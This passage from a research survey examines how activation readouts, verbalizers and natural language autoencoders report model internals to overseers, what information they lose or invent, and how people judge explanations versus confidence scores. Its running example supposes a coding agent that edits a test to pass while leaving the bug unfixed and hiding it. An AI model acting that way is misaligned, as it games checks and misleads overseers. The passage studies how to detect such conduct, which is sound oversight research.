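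### Neurons as reasons

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) treats a neuron as a reason for or against a proposition and assigns that reason a numerical strength. The method is an attempt at a first step in Chalmers's programme, and its output combines a claim with a score.

The method starts with a sample of cases, such as labelled images of handwritten digits. The proposition "this is a 3" corresponds to the set of images that show a 3. The researchers run the network on every image *k*, record the neuron's activation *a*_*k*, and multiply the image's prior probability by e^(*a*_*k*). After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, images that activate the neuron strongly have become more probable. The neuron's strength in favour of a proposition *A* is

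½ log(new odds of *A* / old odds of *A*).

If a neuron has an activation of 2 for every image of a 3 and 0 for every other digit, its strength for "this is a 3" is exactly 1. One neuron in a trained network had a strength of 2.36, which means that its activations multiply the odds of the proposition by about 112. If a tenth of the images show a 3, this raises the probability from 10% to 93%. A negative strength means that the neuron's activations are evidence against the proposition. A neuron can have strengths for many propositions at once, which suits neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A group of neurons can also have a strength, calculated from the sum of their activations.

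Hornischer and Leitgeb tested the strengths by reversing and amplifying the activations of the 20 neurons in a hidden layer that counted most strongly against the correct digit. For nine of the ten digits, this made the network give a wrong answer every time. For most digits, they could make it give a particular wrong answer only about 60% of the time.

The method needs no training, and the researchers also applied it to language models, for example to find neurons that favour the proposition that a prompt is positive. But someone has to label the cases, as with a probe. The strength describes a neuron's behaviour over the whole sample, and its scale is somewhat arbitrary. If a developer doubled a neuron's activations and halved the weights applied to them, the network would give the same answers, but the strength would change. The method also doesn't help with goals, because a reason to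 believe that an image shows a 3 is at most evidence of a belief.

### Does a model have beliefs to report?

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises an old philosophical problem for thought logging. W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson argued that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may explain a person's behaviour equally well. If that is also true of an AI agent, its thought log will depend partly on the interpreter's choices, and there may be no single correct log.

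A language model's beliefs are harder to infer than an animal's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we usually know roughly what animals want, such as food or safety, so we can infer their beliefs from what they do. With a language model, we may be unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. If a chatbot that takes no actions contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which statement expresses its real belief.

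Chalmers accepts that theories based on use leave many attitudes undetermined, and favours combining use with information. He suggests that a model whose answers depend on the wording of the question makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. A log could record these judgements, since its entries are timestamped.

The problem seems less serious for oversight than for philosophy. If two interpretations would lead an overseer to act differently, they usually predict different behaviour in some situation, so a test may be able to separate them. If they predict the same behaviour everywhere, the overseer would take the same precautions under either. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also takes a practical view, testing whether a model's outputs fit an underlying belief state that also predicts its other outputs. It concludes that attributing beliefs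 to models can be a useful abstraction, although the tests covered only one-off decisions, not long tasks like the coding agent's.

A second objection is that "belief" and "desire" are the wrong words. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) warns that terms such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland consider belief and desire crude categories even for humans. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein) is more sympathetic to the ordinary terms. It argues that language models have internal representations on the main philosophical accounts, but leaves open whether they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require.

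Chalmers replies with "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind. For example, we can say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70 without deciding whether it has desires. Researchers could also replace "belief" and "goal" with more precise categories as they learn more. In a later paper, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers similarly describes language models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".

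Using "goal" in a generalized sense that also covers thermostats is a reasonable way to avoid an argument about minds, but it makes the log less informative. We know roughly what to expect from a person who wants to hide a mistake. A thermostat's goal of 70 degrees gives us no reason to expect similar behavior, such as hiding the cold from its owner. If a log attributes a generalized goal to the coding agent, the overseer also needs to know what agents with such goals tend to do.

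Some philosophers would say that activations can't settle whether a model believes something. According to *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, belief depends on actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, whatever the underlying architecture. On that view, a readout of activations can be evidence for a belief, but the claim that the model holds that belief is correct only if the model would also behave accordingly.

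The third objection is that a fixed vocabulary misses whatever its designers didn't foresee. If a passage described a smuggler with a false passport, the probes that Feng and colleagues built might report the smuggler's favourite food but not the passport. Chalmers calls the method "far from open-ended" and suggests using SAEs to find the concepts and binding probes to assemble them into propositions. Chalmers also suggests new notation for any propositions that have no equivalent in a human language. Until such extensions work, an empty log mostly shows that the probes detected none of the propositions on their list.

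### The parts of a usable claim

Lewis suggested a format for Karl's attitudes that includes the kind of attitude, its degree, the time, and a sentence that expresses the proposition. An overseer also needs to know how reliable the claim is and how to check it. For the coding agent, a usable claim might look like this:

| Part | Example | Can present methods fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The test passes while the function stays unrepaired | Simple facts from a fixed list; otherwise only free text that needs checking |
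| Attitude | The agent intends this | Not reliably |
| Confidence | 0.80 | Only with labelled cases for calibration |
| Location | Layer 30, at the token where the edit begins | Yes |
| Supporting readouts | Cheating probe, 0.91; feature "making an error message disappear", 3.7 | Yes, but they may share errors |
| Test that could refute it | Tell the agent that 10.35 is correct and see whether it repairs the function | Often, if the overseer can rerun the agent |

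The content has to state who does what, and it must be able to express negation. "The agent hides the bug from the user", "the user hides the bug from the agent" and "the agent does not hide the bug" must produce three different entries. Binding probes are a first step toward identifying who plays which role, but current tools can express claims this complex only as free text.

The largest gap is in identifying the model's attitude to a proposition, such as whether it is a goal or a prediction. The closest existing tools are probes for statements that a model believes are false, such as those of Hollinsworth and colleagues, but they don't make this distinction. Researchers can get labelled examples by training goals into a model, as Wu and Che did with hidden objectives, but nobody knows whether a readout trained on planted goals would also detect goals that arise on their own.

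The confidence slot is easy to misread because it could hold either of two numbers. In Chalmers's chess example, 0.8 is the program's own credence that the move will win, but in the claim about the coding agent, 0.80 is the tool's confidence that the agent has the intention. A claim about credence needs a separate place for each number, since a tool might be 95% confident that the agent puts its chance of being caught at 30%. The tool's confidence is hard to calibrate for attitudes. In the secret-word tests of activation oracles, researchers could recalibrate the scores because they had chosen the words and knew the right answers.

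Location is easy to record, but giving it as a single token may suggest more precision than the claim has, since the agent may have formed its intention a thousand tokens before the edit. The supporting readouts in the table also come from the same activation, and both might be responding to the subject of the file. An earlier statement by the agent, such as a complaint that the function was too hard to repair, would be more independent evidence.

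A good experiment would distinguish the claim from its most plausible alternative, which here is that the agent honestly believes the test is wrong. The overseer could restart the agent just before it edits the test, with a note in the file explaining why 10.35 is the correct price. An agent that had made an honest mistake should then repair the function, while one that wants the tests to pass without a repair should still edit the test or find another shortcut. Because models often behave differently from one run to the next, the overseer would need to compare many runs with and without the note.

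## How much is lost, or invented, when activations become a report?

Reducing an activation to one number, a few labels or a few sentences always loses information. An overseer needs to know whether the lost information would have changed a decision, and whether the tool has added anything that wasn't in the activation.

### The data processing inequality

Suppose an overseer wants to know a fact, *Y*, such as whether a model believes it is being tested. A tool computes a readout, *Z*, from an activation, *h*. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *Z*) is the number of bits by which the readout reduces uncertainty about the fact. If the tool uses nothing except the activation, apart from random choices unrelated to the fact, then

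*I*(*Y*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *h*).

In words, a readout computed only from an activation can't tell anyone more about a fact than the activation does. This is the data processing inequality. To prove it, add up what the activation and the readout reveal together, in two different orders:

*I*(*Y*; *h*, *Z*) = *I*(*Y*; *h*) + *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *h*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z*) + *I*(*Y*; *h* | *Z*).

The term *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *h*) is zero, because someone who has the activation learns nothing more about the fact from a readout of it. That leaves

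*I*(*Y*; *Z*) = *I*(*Y*; *h*) − *I*(*Y*; *h* | *Z*).

The last term is the loss, which is what someone could still learn from the activation after seeing the readout. The loss depends on the question, so a single number that loses nothing relevant to one fact may lose nearly everything relevant to another.

The inequality limits how much information a report can carry, but not how much the tool can invent. A tool that ignored the activation and wrote a plausible story would satisfy it, with *I*(*Y*; *Z*) = 0.

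A verbalizer can break the premise that the report depends only on the activations, because it is a language model with its own prompt, *Q*, and its own knowledge, *W*. The limit then becomes *I*(*Y*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *h*, *Q*, *W*). With this extra information, an activation oracle can infer that a user is Irish when the activations encode only the clues.

An NLA's verbalizer reads only the activation and a fixed prompt, so its text can't contain more about a particular conversation than the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves this, and adds that the text might still make a fact easier to use for a reader with limited computing power. It also qualifies Gao's point that activations add nothing for an ideal reader of the transcript, which holds only if that reader knows the model's weights. An overseer who doesn't know the weights can learn about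 them from the activations, such as a habit left by fine-tuning that doesn't show in the transcript. But even a perfect report on one activation might omit what decides the model's output, because later layers also draw on the activations at earlier tokens.

### What a bare claim costs

Suppose an overseer wants to halt any safety test in which the model believes it is being tested, because that belief spoils the run. Halting a sound run loses 10 units, and letting a spoiled run continue loses 5. If *p* is the probability that a run is spoiled, the expected loss is 10(1 − *p*) from halting and 5*p* from continuing, so halting is better when *p* is above 2/3.

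Suppose a calibrated tool gives half of the runs a score of 0.55 and the other half 0.95. The overseer might receive the score, or only the claim "the model believes it is being tested", which the tool reports whenever the score is above 0.5.

| Report | Runs at 0.55 | Runs at 0.95 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Continue: 5 × 0.55 = 2.75 | Halt: 10 × 0.05 = 0.50 | 1.625 |
| Bare claim | Halt: 10 × 0.45 = 4.50 | Halt: 10 × 0.05 = 0.50 | 2.5 |

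An overseer who sees only the claim knows just that 75% of these runs are spoiled, and so halts them all. Because the claim is the same for every run, it gives no information about whether a particular run is spoiled, while the score gives 0.17 bits.

The damage comes from dropping the probability, not from using words. "The model believes it is being tested, confidence 0.55" would preserve the information in the score. A bare claim would also be enough in this example if the tool made it only above 2/3, but the developer would then have built one overseer's losses into the report. Suppose runs at 0.75 and 0.95 are equally common, and a second overseer assigns a loss of 45 to halting a sound run. This overseer should halt only above 0.9, but both scores pass the 2/3 cutoff and produce the same claim. Given only that claim, their best option is to let every run continue, with an average loss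 of 4.25. With the scores, they would halt only the runs at 0.95, and the average loss would fall to 3.

These results assume that the scores are calibrated. If 75% of the first overseer's runs were really spoiled at either score, the scores would not help tell spoiled runs from sound ones. An overseer who trusted them would still let the 0.55 runs continue, and the average cost would rise to 3.125, compared with 2.5 for the bare claim. Recalibration would move both scores to 0.75 and bring the cost down to 2.5, but the scores would still be no more useful than the claim.

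### One score, two causes

Scores also lose information. A score of 0.95 doesn't show why the model believes it is being tested. The prompt might read like an exam question and need rewriting, or the model might have noticed a folder named after the test, which should be renamed.

If the two causes are equally common and the wrong repair wastes 4 units, an overseer with only the score has to guess, and wastes 2 units on average. A written explanation that names the right cause 80% of the time reduces this to 0.8. An explanation that is right half the time is no better than guessing, and an overseer who trusts a less accurate one does worse than guessing. When there are more possible causes, an explanation can be less accurate and still help. With ten equally likely causes, a guess is right 10% of the time, so an explanation that is right 30% of the time helps.

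Separate scores from probes for exam-like prompts and for telltale file names would also distinguish the two causes, but only if somebody had thought of both beforehand.

### The model's knowledge or the tool's?

An explanation can be correct without telling an overseer anything about the model. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, define privileged information as what can be learned from a model's internals but not by prompting it. They tested two kinds of verbalizer on simple facts in six categories, such as which currency a country uses. One was a decoder trained on the LatentQA questions and answers. The other, Patchscopes, needs no training and inserts an activation into a language model as it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is".

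For comparison, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, without the activations. With Llama, this baseline and the trained decoder were each right 64% of the time on average. With Ministral, the baseline did better, at 68% to the decoder's 61%. Patchscopes scored far lower with both models. They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had an ordinary language model answer from the reconstruction. When the reconstruction used the activations of every token, this method matched the decoder in most categories.

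So a verbalizer can do well on these benchmarks just by recovering the text, which an overseer usually has already. The tool in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) explicitly rebuilds the source text from the activation, and a separate question-answering model then reads the result. It beat the strongest alternative at recovering details by up to 9.3 percentage points. The overseer can also inspect the rebuilt text, which should make mistakes easier to trace. But this design seems better suited to questions about what a model has read than to questions about what it intends.

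To separate what the target model had learned from what the verbalizers had learned, Li and colleagues trained only the target on facts about invented people. Neither verbalizer gave a right answer in any category. In another version, the target learned shuffled facts that no longer fitted the stereotypes suggested by people's names, and the verbalizers' answers matched the stereotypes better than the facts.

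In a reverse version of the experiment, the verbalizer was taught the invented facts and given activations from a target that had never learned them. A faithful tool would have found none of these facts to report, but the trained decoder still gave the right answer 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the category. An overseer would find such errors very hard to catch, because the stated facts are correct and only the suggestion that the target knows them is false.

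Some of these answers must be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the decoder did no better when the target had also learned the facts, averaging 24%, compared with 27% when only the decoder knew them. A linear probe scored about 25%, so it isn't clear how much the activations contained. The models were also small, with about 8 billion parameters. Broader training may help a little, since the activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues recovered some facts about invented people.

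### The answer, the pressure and the missing link

Overseers often want to know why a model did something, which is harder than naming a currency. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* (August 2026), Sood tested whether explanations from two of the smaller released NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model, reveal that outside pressure changed a model's answer.

Sood asked each model opinion questions from international surveys, once plainly and once with pressure towards one option. The pressure was a short biography of someone who preferred that option, a sentence stating that most people had chosen it, or four earlier questions whose answers were all the same letter. A run counted as swayed if the model switched to the favoured option. The NLA generated an explanation of one activation from the pressured run, at the last token of the prompt. Sood then trained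 a simple classifier to make predictions from the words and word pairs in the explanation, and tested it on questions it had not seen.

From the text alone, the classifier predicted the model's answer with an AUROC of 0.992 and the direction of the pressure with an AUROC of 0.814. On whether the pressure had changed the answer, it reached only 0.601. Probes on the same activations did better:

| Pressure | From the answer alone | From the explanation | One-dimensional probe | Larger probe |
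|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography with a stated preference | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.490 | 0.683 |
| "Most people chose this" | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.765 | 0.859 |

All figures are AUROCs for predicting whether a run was swayed. The explanations didn't improve the prediction beyond what the answer alone allowed. For the second kind of pressure, a probe restricted to one dimension of the activation predicted better than the whole explanation.

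Sood acknowledges that the probes had an advantage because they were trained for this one question and the NLAs weren't. It is also unclear what the probes detected. The activation from the pressured run contains no trace of the plain run, so a probe may have learned to recognise questions on which the model has no firm view and is therefore easy to push. Even so, the activations contained something relevant to the question that the NLAs' text left out.

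On a different dataset, in which users state an opinion before asking a question, the explanations did much better, with AUROCs between 0.829 and 0.920. But that dataset has only 32 distinct claims, so similar wording may have made classification easier. The classifier may also have missed meanings that a careful reader would have found. Sood didn't have the hardware to test the larger NLAs.

The results do agree with the hint experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, where the explanations also left out something that a probe could detect. The same paper measured how much ordinary detail is lost. A language model had to pick the true description of a conversation from among eight false ones, which differed in one or two claims, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark". Each kind of evidence was scored on a scale where 0% matched the performance with a mismatched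 explanation and 100% was a perfect ranking. The NLA's explanation scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, while the transcript scored 92 to 100%. When the false descriptions came from different conversations, monitors that used the Qwen explanations or activations scored 58 to 74%. The explanations mostly preserve the topic but mostly lose the detail needed to tell a true account from a close but false one.

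### Why reconstruction doesn't prevent the loss

Sood suspects that the training objective is responsible, because it rewards only reconstruction. Stating a fact that accounts for 0.1% of the variance in the activations can raise the fraction of variance explained by only about 0.001, so training gives the verbalizer little reward for including it, however much the fact matters to an overseer.

To test this idea, Sood added a sentence to each explanation stating, correctly or incorrectly, that the user's opinion had influenced the model. The true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than the false one, and both did worse than an unrelated sentence of similar length. This result is consistent with the idea but doesn't settle it, because the reconstructor was probably trained on few sentences of this kind and may not have learned to use them.

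*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves something more general about reconstruction. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "trademark" and "copyright" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before it rebuilds the activation. The reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but anyone who reads the text in between will believe the wrong thing. The same holds for any consistent relabelling, σ, of the possible texts. If *V* is the verbalizer and *R* the reconstructor, then

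(*R* ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ *V*) = *R* ∘ *V*.

No reconstruction score can guarantee that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean. In practice, the warm start on ordinary English keeps the text roughly readable. The paper tested two NLAs for private codes and found some sign of one in Gemma's but none in Qwen's. Such codes didn't explain why details went missing.

### A judge that missed a planted word

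Researchers often have a language model grade explanations, which adds another stage at which information can disappear. If the judge reads only the text, the data processing inequality applies again, and its verdict, *D*, can't contain more about the fact than the text does:

*I*(*Y*; *D*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *h*).

Sood tested how much a judge would miss. The judge saw two explanations at a time, one from a swayed run and one from an unswayed run with the same answer, and had to pick the swayed one. It did very well when Sood added a sentence naming the influence, and much worse without it. Sood then gave every swayed explanation a word that appeared in none of the others. A judge that used this word could have scored 100%, but the actual scores were 43.0% on the Qwen explanations and 70.5% on the Gemma ones, where chance is 50%.

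The test may be harder than it looks, because a judge without the information that the odd word marked swayed runs could detect the word and still fail. Sood accepts that the set-up may be at fault, and used the word classifier for the main results instead. Even so, when an automated judge finds no sign of influence in an explanation, the sign may be absent or the judge may have missed it. Planting a known sign in some of the explanations is an easy way to estimate how often the judge misses one.

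### Can an account in words ever be complete?

Mickens, in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* (2026), questions more broadly whether models that learn to produce language also compute in it. Mickens points to evidence that both a model's written output and the linguistic features researchers extract from its internals can be unreliable guides to its computation. If that is right, better verbalizers may narrow the gap between report and computation, but no description in words will be complete.

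Taken literally, this is true of any short readout. An explanation of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 8,300 bits, while an activation of 5,000 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 80,000. This limit comes from the explanation's length, because anyone could write out all 5,000 numbers in words without losing anything, though the result would be useless.

Incompleteness alone is also a weak objection to written reports, because scores leave out even more. The overseer of the safety tests needed only the probability that a run was spoiled, which a calibrated score supplies while discarding almost everything else in the activation. Mickens's argument is more troubling when the overseer needs the missing part and no word fits it. For example, the coding agent's edit might depend on an internal quantity that rises when the tests are weak, the deadline is close and the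 user has been friendly. English has no word for this quantity, so a verbalizer would have to use an approximation like "expects not to be caught", which is partly right but could mislead an overseer about when the agent will make such an edit again.

*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* explains how this could happen even if activations are sums of separate directions. Many of those directions might not correspond to any concept people can interpret. A feature list could then contain the right directions, but even careful labelling couldn't give many of them accurate short names.

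Probes avoid part of the problem. A probe for deception can work even if the model has no concept of deception, and we can test whether it does on held-out data. But someone used the word "deception" to decide which examples to label. If the model's categories divide cases differently from ours, the probe may work on those examples and fail on new ones. That might help explain why the deception probes that Natarajan and colleagues tested depended so heavily on the wording of their training prompts. An overseer who sees "deception: 0.91" is also reading a word as well as a number, and the word comes with assumptions.

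A developer can rely even less on language by taking the labels from events, because nobody then has to name the internal state that leads to a failure. For the coding agent, the label might be whether a hidden test later failed or whether someone had to undo the agent's changes. The score would forecast that something will go wrong, but the overseer would still have to find out what the agent was doing.

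## Do people judge better with numbers, explanations or stated claims?

In most experiments, people who see an AI system's advice with an explanation judge no more accurately than people who see it with a confidence score. Explanations also tend to make people accept wrong advice, and they help mainly when they let people find a mistake quickly. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks such as predicting incomes, classifying reviews and solving mazes, so it applies to readouts of activations only by analogy.

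### A confidence score and a bar chart

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 crowd workers to predict whether people in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions from eight attributes, such as age and occupation. For each prediction, they gave their own answer, saw some information from an AI model, and then chose whether to submit their answer or the model's. They earned 5 cents for a correct answer and lost 2 for a wrong one. Half of the participants also saw the model's confidence, in the form "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one".

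When people couldn't see the model's confidence score, they switched to its answer about equally often whether its confidence was near certainty or close to chance. When they could see the score, they switched much more often if it was above 80%. The score therefore helped people decide when to trust the model, but it didn't make their final answers more accurate. People working alone were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. They also had trouble with the cases where the model had low confidence, so when a low score led them to rely on themselves, their answers were no better than the model's.

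In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the score with a bar chart of how much each attribute raised or lowered the prediction, which is somewhat like a feature list. The chart didn't help people distinguish the model's confident predictions from its doubtful ones, and accuracy didn't improve. But only nine people saw the charts, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

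An overseer might do better than these participants by knowing something the tool doesn't, for example that the user had asked the coding agent to update the tests. Zhang and colleagues tried to give participants this kind of advantage by withholding marital status, the most informative attribute, from one version of the model and telling them so. Participants relied on that version as much as on the one that used marital status.

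### Persuasive whether right or wrong

If an AI is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them trust it more will improve their results, even if they trust it blindly. To prevent this, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks, with around 100 in each condition after screening. Two tasks were to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, and the third was to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The explanations highlighted influential passages in the reviews or gave a short written argument for an answer to the logic question.

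On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's advice and its confidence were right 89% of the time. People who also saw an explanation of the AI's choice were right 88% of the time, which isn't a significant difference. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

The average combined two opposite effects on the beer reviews and the logic questions. Explanations improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations instead raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes without help and learned to rely on the AI less.

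They also tested explanations that argued for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed less often with the AI's doubtful advice, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because it is easier to doubt an answer than to find the right one. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw a version with passages chosen by an expert rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The first group was no more accurate, so asking overseers which format they prefer is a poor way to choose one.

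Experiments with language models have mostly found the same pattern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered factual questions with help from ChatGPT. Explanations made them rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers somewhat less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. An overseer might become suspicious of the written explanation that gave a singer three different names.

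An explanation can even outweigh information that the reader has and the AI lacks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers explicitly told people that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information. People agreed with the AI in 77.3% of cases when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning, and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. If the user had asked the coding agent to update the tests, an overseer who read a fluent account of how it was cheating might give that instruction too little weight.

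*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether people notice mistakes in an AI's step-by-step reasoning. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed. An overseer who already suspects the coding agent may therefore accept a bad explanation of why it is guilty.

The evidence that explanations make people more confident in their own judgments is less consistent than the evidence that they make people more likely to accept advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's accuracy was 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation, while their confidence rose during the task. But *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports no evidence that explanations raised confidence beyond the slight increase from the AI's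 advice. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checking facts were less confident with explanations than with retrieved passages, both when they were right and when they were wrong.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see exactly how it works. Over four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some saw the formula, with the weight on each feature, and others saw only its prediction. The formula used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour must have come from the presentation.

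In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, although following the predictions more closely would have made them more accurate.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the formula, which showed the cause of the error, corrected it less than people who saw only the prediction. A repeat with 750 people and lower, more typical US prices gave the same result.

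The formula seems to have distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the first two experiments. In the fourth, when some people saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

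These results suggest two easy precautions. An overseer could record a judgement of the transcript before opening the readout, and the tool could flag inputs unlike those used to test it. Both would need testing, since a transcript is much longer than a list of eight features. The results are also a reason not to show an auditor every active feature by default, because people found the eight-feature formula the hardest to predict, and those who saw it made the largest errors in their own price estimates.

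### Longer text and greater confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's internal confidence with the impression its explanation makes on readers. The study had 301 participants, who read a model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They never saw the probability that the model itself assigned to its answer. In the first set of experiments, 122 of them read the models' ordinary explanations. The table gives AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones:

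| Questions and model | Model's internal confidence | People reading the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| Multiple choice, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| Trivia, GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models had useful information about their own reliability, but their explanations conveyed little of it. People did only slightly better than chance, and on the multiple-choice questions they were usually too confident in the answers.

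The other 179 participants saw explanations that varied in length and in expressed certainty. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest were nine-word statements such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC for this task was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word statements.

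The wording of the uncertainty worked much better. People gave the lowest probabilities after "I am not sure", higher ones after "I am somewhat sure", and the highest after "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates in those cases were better calibrated than with ordinary explanations, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was a reanalysis of existing answers, so it still needs a direct test. As in the income experiment, better calibration didn't make people's own answers more accurate, because few of them knew enough to correct the model.

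This suggests that a written explanation of activations should be short and begin with a measured confidence level. The case for brevity is weaker than the case for stating confidence, since the length of the reasoning barely affected agreement in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*. Stating confidence helps only if it comes from a calibrated measurement. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites findings that English-language models are less accurate when they use expressions of certainty, so an overseer shouldn't treat a confident tone as a measurement.

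### When is an explanation worth checking?

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment in which 340 people had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For half of the participants, it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

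In easy mazes, the highlighted path made no difference, presumably because people could solve the maze just as quickly themselves. In hard mazes, which were 50 squares wide, it reduced overreliance and increased accuracy. The estimated reduction in overreliance was 1.74 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% credible interval of 0.89 to 2.76. For mazes of medium difficulty, the estimate was 0.92, with an interval of −0.31 to 2.08, so it is unclear whether the path reduced overreliance there.

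Another 170 people were given the path in words, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong answers than people with the highlighted path, and about as many as people with no explanation. A written path contains the same information, but following it through a maze takes much more effort. In a small follow-up, the highlighted path changed colour wherever it went through a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

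Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. We can see how this works with some simple arithmetic. Suppose a readout is wrong with probability *q*, accepting a wrong one costs *L*, checking the explanation costs *c*, and working out the answer without the tool costs *d*. If a check catches every error, and the overseer then works out the answer alone, the average costs are

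accept: *qL*; work it out alone: *d*; check: *c* + *qd*.

Suppose the chance that a readout is wrong, *q*, is 0.1, accepting a wrong one loses *L* = 300 minutes, and working alone takes *d* = 40 minutes. Accepting every readout then loses 30 minutes on average, which is less than working alone takes. If the explanation takes two minutes to check, checking takes an average of 6 minutes, including the time spent working alone when the readout is wrong. If the explanation takes 35 minutes to check, that average rises to 39, and an overseer who wants to save time will accept the readout unchecked. A format can thus cause overreliance even in people who fully understand it.

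*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the stronger claim that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. For example, a quoted passage from a trusted source can settle a factual question immediately, while highlighted words in a review show why an AI called it positive but not whether it is. The paper lists 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanation let people verify the answer, people working with the AI did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination failed to beat the better of the two. It succeeded in the remaining three, but people had also succeeded with only the AI's advice and confidence.

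The list is suggestive, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and the experiments differed in many other ways. The maze study is better evidence because it varied how much effort checking took while keeping the AI's accuracy the same.

The account is harder to apply to oversight. Fok and Weld limit it to decisions about individual cases and exclude debugging and auditing, where they say explanations may well be useful. They also consider it largely irrelevant whether an explanation describes the AI's reasoning faithfully, because someone judging a beer review needs to know about the review, not the AI. But an overseer does need to know about the AI, and a readout could point to a real problem in the transcript and still mislead the overseer about why the agent caused it.

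Some claims are easier to confirm than to rule out. A valid path proves that a maze has an exit, but an invalid path leaves the question open. A readout can cite the line where the coding agent changed the test, which anyone can check in a minute, but no single line can show that a 10,000-token transcript contains no cheating. The transcript also can't confirm claims about what the agent expects of the user.

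Overseers may also choose the wrong check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A structured claim might help if it includes a test that could refute it.

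### Averages over hundreds of experiments

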